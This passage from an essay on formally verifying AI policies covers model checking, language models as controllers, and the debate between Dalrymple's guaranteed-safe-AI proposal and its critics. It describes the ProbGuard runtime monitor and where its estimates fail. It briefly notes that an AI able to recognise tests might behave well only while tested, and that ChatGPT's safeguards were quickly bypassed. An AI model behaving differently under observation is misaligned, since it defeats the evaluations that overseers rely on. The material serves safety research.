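A model with ten variables that each take ten values has 10¹⁰ states, and each further variable of this size multiplies that number by ten. Storing one eight-byte number for each of 10¹⁰ states takes 80 gigabytes, not counting the transitions. In the 2022 collision benchmark, COOL-MC took 3,909 seconds to build a Markov chain of 1.77 million states. At that rate, 10¹⁰ states would take more than eight months, unless the policy visited only a small part of them.

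Grouping states helps if the groups preserve the differences that matter to the check. In a 2022 study that Mazouni and colleagues review, Vinzent and colleagues describe each state by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions and check the policy on combinations of answers. This method worked on more problems than listing the states one by one, but it needs the network's weights and a person to choose the questions.

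For methods that only query the network, its size matters because it affects how long each answer takes. Gross and colleagues timed small language models used as policies. On the 17 states of Frozen Lake, Llama 3.2 took 13 seconds. A DeepSeek model with half as many weights took 15,276 seconds, or about 15 minutes per state, probably because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the stock-market task, Llama 3.2 took 678 seconds for 691 states, and the DeepSeek model did not finish within five hours. At one second per answer, a million states would take more than eleven days, although many queries could run in parallel.

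The five models performed poorly. Three ran the taxi out of fuel with probability 1, although the prompt gave the location of the gas station. On Frozen Lake, four fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for the trained network. The fifth, Mistral, never fell in, but it never reached the frisbee either, because its chain had only four states and the shortest route crosses seven cells. Larger and newer models might do much better, but each answer would still take time.

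### Memory and partial observation

In those experiments, the language model received a fresh prompt in every state. A deployed agent usually also reads a record of its earlier steps, so it can act differently in the same state depending on how it got there. Each history then becomes a separate state, as the first section explained. In the corridor, a robot that is still walking after twenty steps could have any of about 400,000 histories, although it is always in one of nine cells. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000 could receive about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ different texts. It will read only a tiny fraction of them, but nobody can list that fraction in advance.

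Agents need memory mainly because they observe only part of the state. The standard model for this is a partially observable MDP, which adds an observation to each state and lets several states share it. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves on a grid of twelve cells and sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. To reach a safe area, the robot has to move right three times and then up, so it has to count its moves. The probability that all three moves to the right succeed is 0.9³ = 0.729.

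Four memory settings are enough for this policy. A finite-state controller consists of a finite set of memory settings, a rule for choosing the action and a rule for updating the setting. The induced chain is therefore finite, here with about 48 states at most, and a model checker can handle it as usual.

Finding a good controller is far harder than checking one. No algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy keeps the probability of staying safe above a given threshold. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any policy does so, then some finite-state controller does too. Their program searches for one in three steps:

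1. A planner uses simulation to suggest an action after a given history.
2. A learning algorithm generalises these suggestions into a finite-state controller.
3. Storm checks the controller. If it fails, the program looks in the failing runs for a history after which the controller and the planner disagree, and learns from it.

The search is certain to succeed if the planner's choices meet the requirement and fit some finite-state controller. Otherwise it may never end. The proof covers the controller, which runs without the planner, so the planner needs no proof.

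Earlier work analysed recurrent networks directly. Mazouni and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Akintunde and colleagues that copies a recurrent network once for every time step, turning it into a larger feed-forward network. A mixed-integer solver then searches for a violation. The method covers a fixed number of steps, requires a linear environment model and scales poorly. It also gives a yes or no instead of a probability. Other researchers extract a finite-state controller from a recurrent network, but Chakraborty and colleagues point out that this extraction comes with no guarantee. Checking the extracted controller with Storm would provide a guarantee if the operator deployed the controller instead of the network.

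### Policies written by language models

A language model can also write the weights of a small policy network, which then makes the decisions. Gross tested this in a November 2026 study. He gave two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the environment model in the PRISM language, the requirement and the shape of the network, and they replied with a number for every weight.

This is possible because a few ReLU units can express an exact rule. For whole numbers, the expression

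max(0, fuel − 3) − max(0, fuel − 4)

equals 1 if the fuel level is at least 4 and 0 otherwise. One more unit can combine several such conditions, and a large weight from that unit to an action makes the network choose that action when all the conditions hold.

In 18 runs on three tasks, every network reached the best possible probability before the language model had received any feedback from the checker. Across all the experiments, 40 of the language models' 95 answers gave a network with the wrong shape, usually because a table of weights had one or two rows too many or too few. The program detected these errors and prompted the model again.

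Gross then took the six networks written to make a taxi complete two jobs and checked them on three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1 and the other two with probability 0. The two-job check could not have revealed this difference because it ends when the second job is done.

Here, Storm checked a small network with at most two hidden layers of 32 units. The language model's size, memory and unreliability don't affect the proof, because the language model has no role after writing the weights. This avoids two of the four obstacles, but the other two remain, since a person had to write the environment model and the largest one had 16,496 states. Storm can solve models of that size directly, without a network.

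### Markov chains learned from an agent's behaviour

Most language-model agents work in environments that nobody has modeled. One can still check some properties of the network alone. ProVe, another tool in Mazouni and colleagues' review, splits the input space into pieces and computes the share of it in which the network breaks a rule. Like a certificate checked only at sampled states, this share does not give a failure probability.

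Another approach is to record an agent's runs and estimate a Markov chain from them. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, is a tool that does this for a household agent that runs on GPT-4o mini in a simulator. An expert chooses yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is an abstract state, so three questions give at most eight. The tool counts how often the runs moved from one abstract state to another. In one example, 31 of 184 steps from "stove off, agent in kitchen" led to "stove on", which gives a probability of about 0.17.

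PRISM then computes, for each abstract state, the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state. While the agent works, a monitor looks up the probability for the current state and, if it is below a threshold, either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

| Intervention | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
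| Stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The warnings prevented about two thirds of the unsafe outcomes and reduced the number of completed tasks by about a fifth, so the monitor is useful. The computed probabilities are much less reliable. Wang and Wei learned each chain from 30 runs, but they calculate that the household chains would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. An error of 0.1 would still be too large to show that an agent breaks a rule less than 1 per cent of the time.

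The program also adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, so that unobserved transitions do not get a probability of zero. Suppose the agent has been in a state ten times, and the state has four possible successors, one of which is unsafe and has never been observed. The estimated probability of moving to the unsafe state is then 1/14, or about 0.07, and comes entirely from the added count.

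Wang and Wei also tested the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms, but in two of seven scenarios the warning came less than half a second before the violation. With a threshold of 0.7, warnings came up to 38.66 seconds before the violation, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so the early warnings do not show that it can tell unsafe scenarios from safe ones.

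A more basic problem is that the chain leaves out the agent's memory. Two runs in the same abstract state can carry different risks if only one agent has a reminder about the stove in its context. Wang and Wei acknowledge that their error bounds don't cover an abstraction that omits something relevant. The monitor's warnings also change the agent's behaviour in ways the recorded runs don't show, because those runs contain no warnings.

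The model checker thus analysed a summary of how one agent had behaved in one setting. Simple counting would estimate the overall rate of violations from the same runs without assuming that the process is Markov, but the chain gives a separate probability for each situation, which a monitor needs. A new prompt, language model or household might require new recordings.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

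Some researchers expect formal guarantees to reach much more capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes three components: a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. In the corridor example, the PRISM file is the world model, the PCTL formula is the specification, and Storm is the verifier. The paper names PCTL as a possible specification language, and one of its authors, Alessandro Abate, also works on the supermartingale certificates described earlier.

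Some researchers argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence in highly capable AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A system that can recognise a test might also behave well only during tests. A proof would cover every situation in the world model, including those no tester tried.

Under the proposal, the verifier can check the AI's output, such as a program or a controller, without anyone having to understand the huge network that produced it. Gross's study follows this pattern on a small scale. Human behaviour is too complex to predict, so the world model can allow a set of behaviours, and the verifier then has to prove safety for each of them.

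How useful that is depends on the set. The worst-case hazard probability stays at 7/1023 if a bystander in the corridor can only make the robot wait, but rises to 1 if the bystander can push the robot into any cell.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount.
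- An AI that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model makes them explicit.

The second reply is the weakest. An AI only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, but a safety proof needs a model of every way an action could cause harm. The AI's predictions may also come from weights that nobody can read or audit. The third reply is correct, but explicit assumptions can still be too uncertain to give a useful bound.

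Dalrymple worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding agency whose Safeguarded AI programme pursues related ideas. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, says the original aim in 2024 was to show that frontier AI can bring economic benefits in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme's theory strand sought mathematical languages for world models, specifications and proofs.

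ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives examples ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Because engineers can describe a program or a chip much more exactly than a city or a human body, these projects will mainly test whether AI can find proofs at scale. They will provide less evidence about whether anyone can build the world models that the broader proposal needs.

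### The case against

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and that the physical world is too hard to turn into symbols accurately. For the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing, for example, engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Historically, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about four fifths of it.

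Biological effects are even harder to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to bound the risk that a DNA synthesis machine produces something harmful. Dickson replies that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same objection and adds that much human RNA has no known function.

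Dickson also doubts that outsiders could use such proofs. Someone who talks to a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the system at the other end is the one the proof covers. Checking this would require continuous inspection of hardware and software.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are theoretical as well as practical. One result is that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. But NP-completeness describes the worst case. Mixed-integer programming, which Bacci and Parker use to verify small policies, is at least as hard in general, yet solvers handle many of these programs. A designer can also choose systems that are easy to verify.

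### Where the two sides disagree

A commenter on Dickson's essay calls it a straw man because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose narrower guarantees, such as a synthesis machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the pathogens are on a fixed list, the proof requires a way to compare sequences but not a simulation of the body. This is far more feasible, as the commenter says, but the machine could still make a harmful sequence that isn't on the list.

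Dickson also reads the proposal as promising a failure rate of zero, but the definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows an upper bound on the probability of failure as well. Dickson considers estimates of failure rates reasonable but much less valuable, since a synthesis machine that makes a dangerous pathogen 1 per cent of the time would not be safe.

In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote an earlier proposal for provably safe AI with Max Tegmark, argued mainly that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones for verification. Another participant answered that this works for some properties but not others. A programmer can prove that a program does what it should, whatever input it receives, but proving that it never harms anything else would require a description of every system it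 could affect. For example, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet.

Omohundro then described the more limited goal of protecting software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI. Untrusted AI systems could submit designs with proofs, and a simple trusted program would check the proofs before anyone used the designs. A critic objected that a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure, and Omohundro agreed that this was a serious problem.

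The two sides now agree on a good deal. Dickson supports verifying the code that runs power plants and water systems, and Omohundro does not claim to prove that a human-like mind always acts safely. They still disagree about harms that spread through biology, society or other people's computers. The evidence so far favours the sceptics here, because none of the studies in the earlier sections has a validated model of systems this open-ended.

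### What cheaper proofs change

In the same discussion, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a PhD by 2026. AI has since gone well beyond this and solved major open problems in mathematics, often with computer-checked proofs. It may therefore make it quick and inexpensive to produce proofs that once took specialists years.

AI could help with several problems from earlier sections. It could search for supermartingale certificates, prove that a model checker's code is correct, or find errors in published theorems, such as the false guarantee for barrier functions. It could also replace a network with something easier to verify. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated program that examined a network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the same algorithm. The researchers then used a language designed for verification to prove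 that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example. As with the decision trees discussed earlier, the proof covers only the new code.

But even if proofs take less work, the model may still be inaccurate or the property may be the wrong one to check. In the corridor example, a better prover would derive 7/1023 faster, but it could not confirm that the slip rate is accurate or that the right cells were marked unsafe. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs, but expected modelling and specification to remain the bottleneck.

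Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could also help there by writing world models as readable programs, proposing specifications and finding cases in which two specifications disagree. Researchers would have to test this ability separately, by comparing the world models' predictions with new observations. Gross's study does not test it, because the language models received both the environment model and the requirement.

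### Results that would change minds

The most useful result for the optimists would be success in the direct test from the previous section, with a failure probability that the team publishes before deployment. If the predicted probability is 0.01 and 30 of 3,000 real runs fail, the exact 95 per cent interval is about 0.007 to 0.014, which is close enough to the prediction to be informative. A single success could be due to luck or an easy environment. Similar results from independent teams, in several environments and after conditions had changed, would be strong evidence against Dickson's view that useful guarantees can't extend to the physical world. So would a DNA synthesis machine whose proven guarantees held under determined attacks by specialists with physical access to it.

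Cheaper proofs would also help test one of Dickson's arguments. Dickson points out that a proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a lot of money, and takes the lack of such proofs as a sign that they are impractical. But they may be lacking because proofs have been too expensive to write. If proofs become cheap and guarantees for physical machines remain rare, supporters of guaranteed safe AI should conclude that modelling was the main obstacle. They should also lose confidence in the approach if verified systems keep failing because of things the models left out.

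For language-model agents, researchers could learn a Markov chain from one set of runs and use it to predict the rate of violations in another. They could then include the previous abstract state in the current one and recompute the probabilities. A large change would mean that the original chain had left out relevant history. Repeating the test with a new prompt or an updated language model would show whether the chain still applies after those changes.
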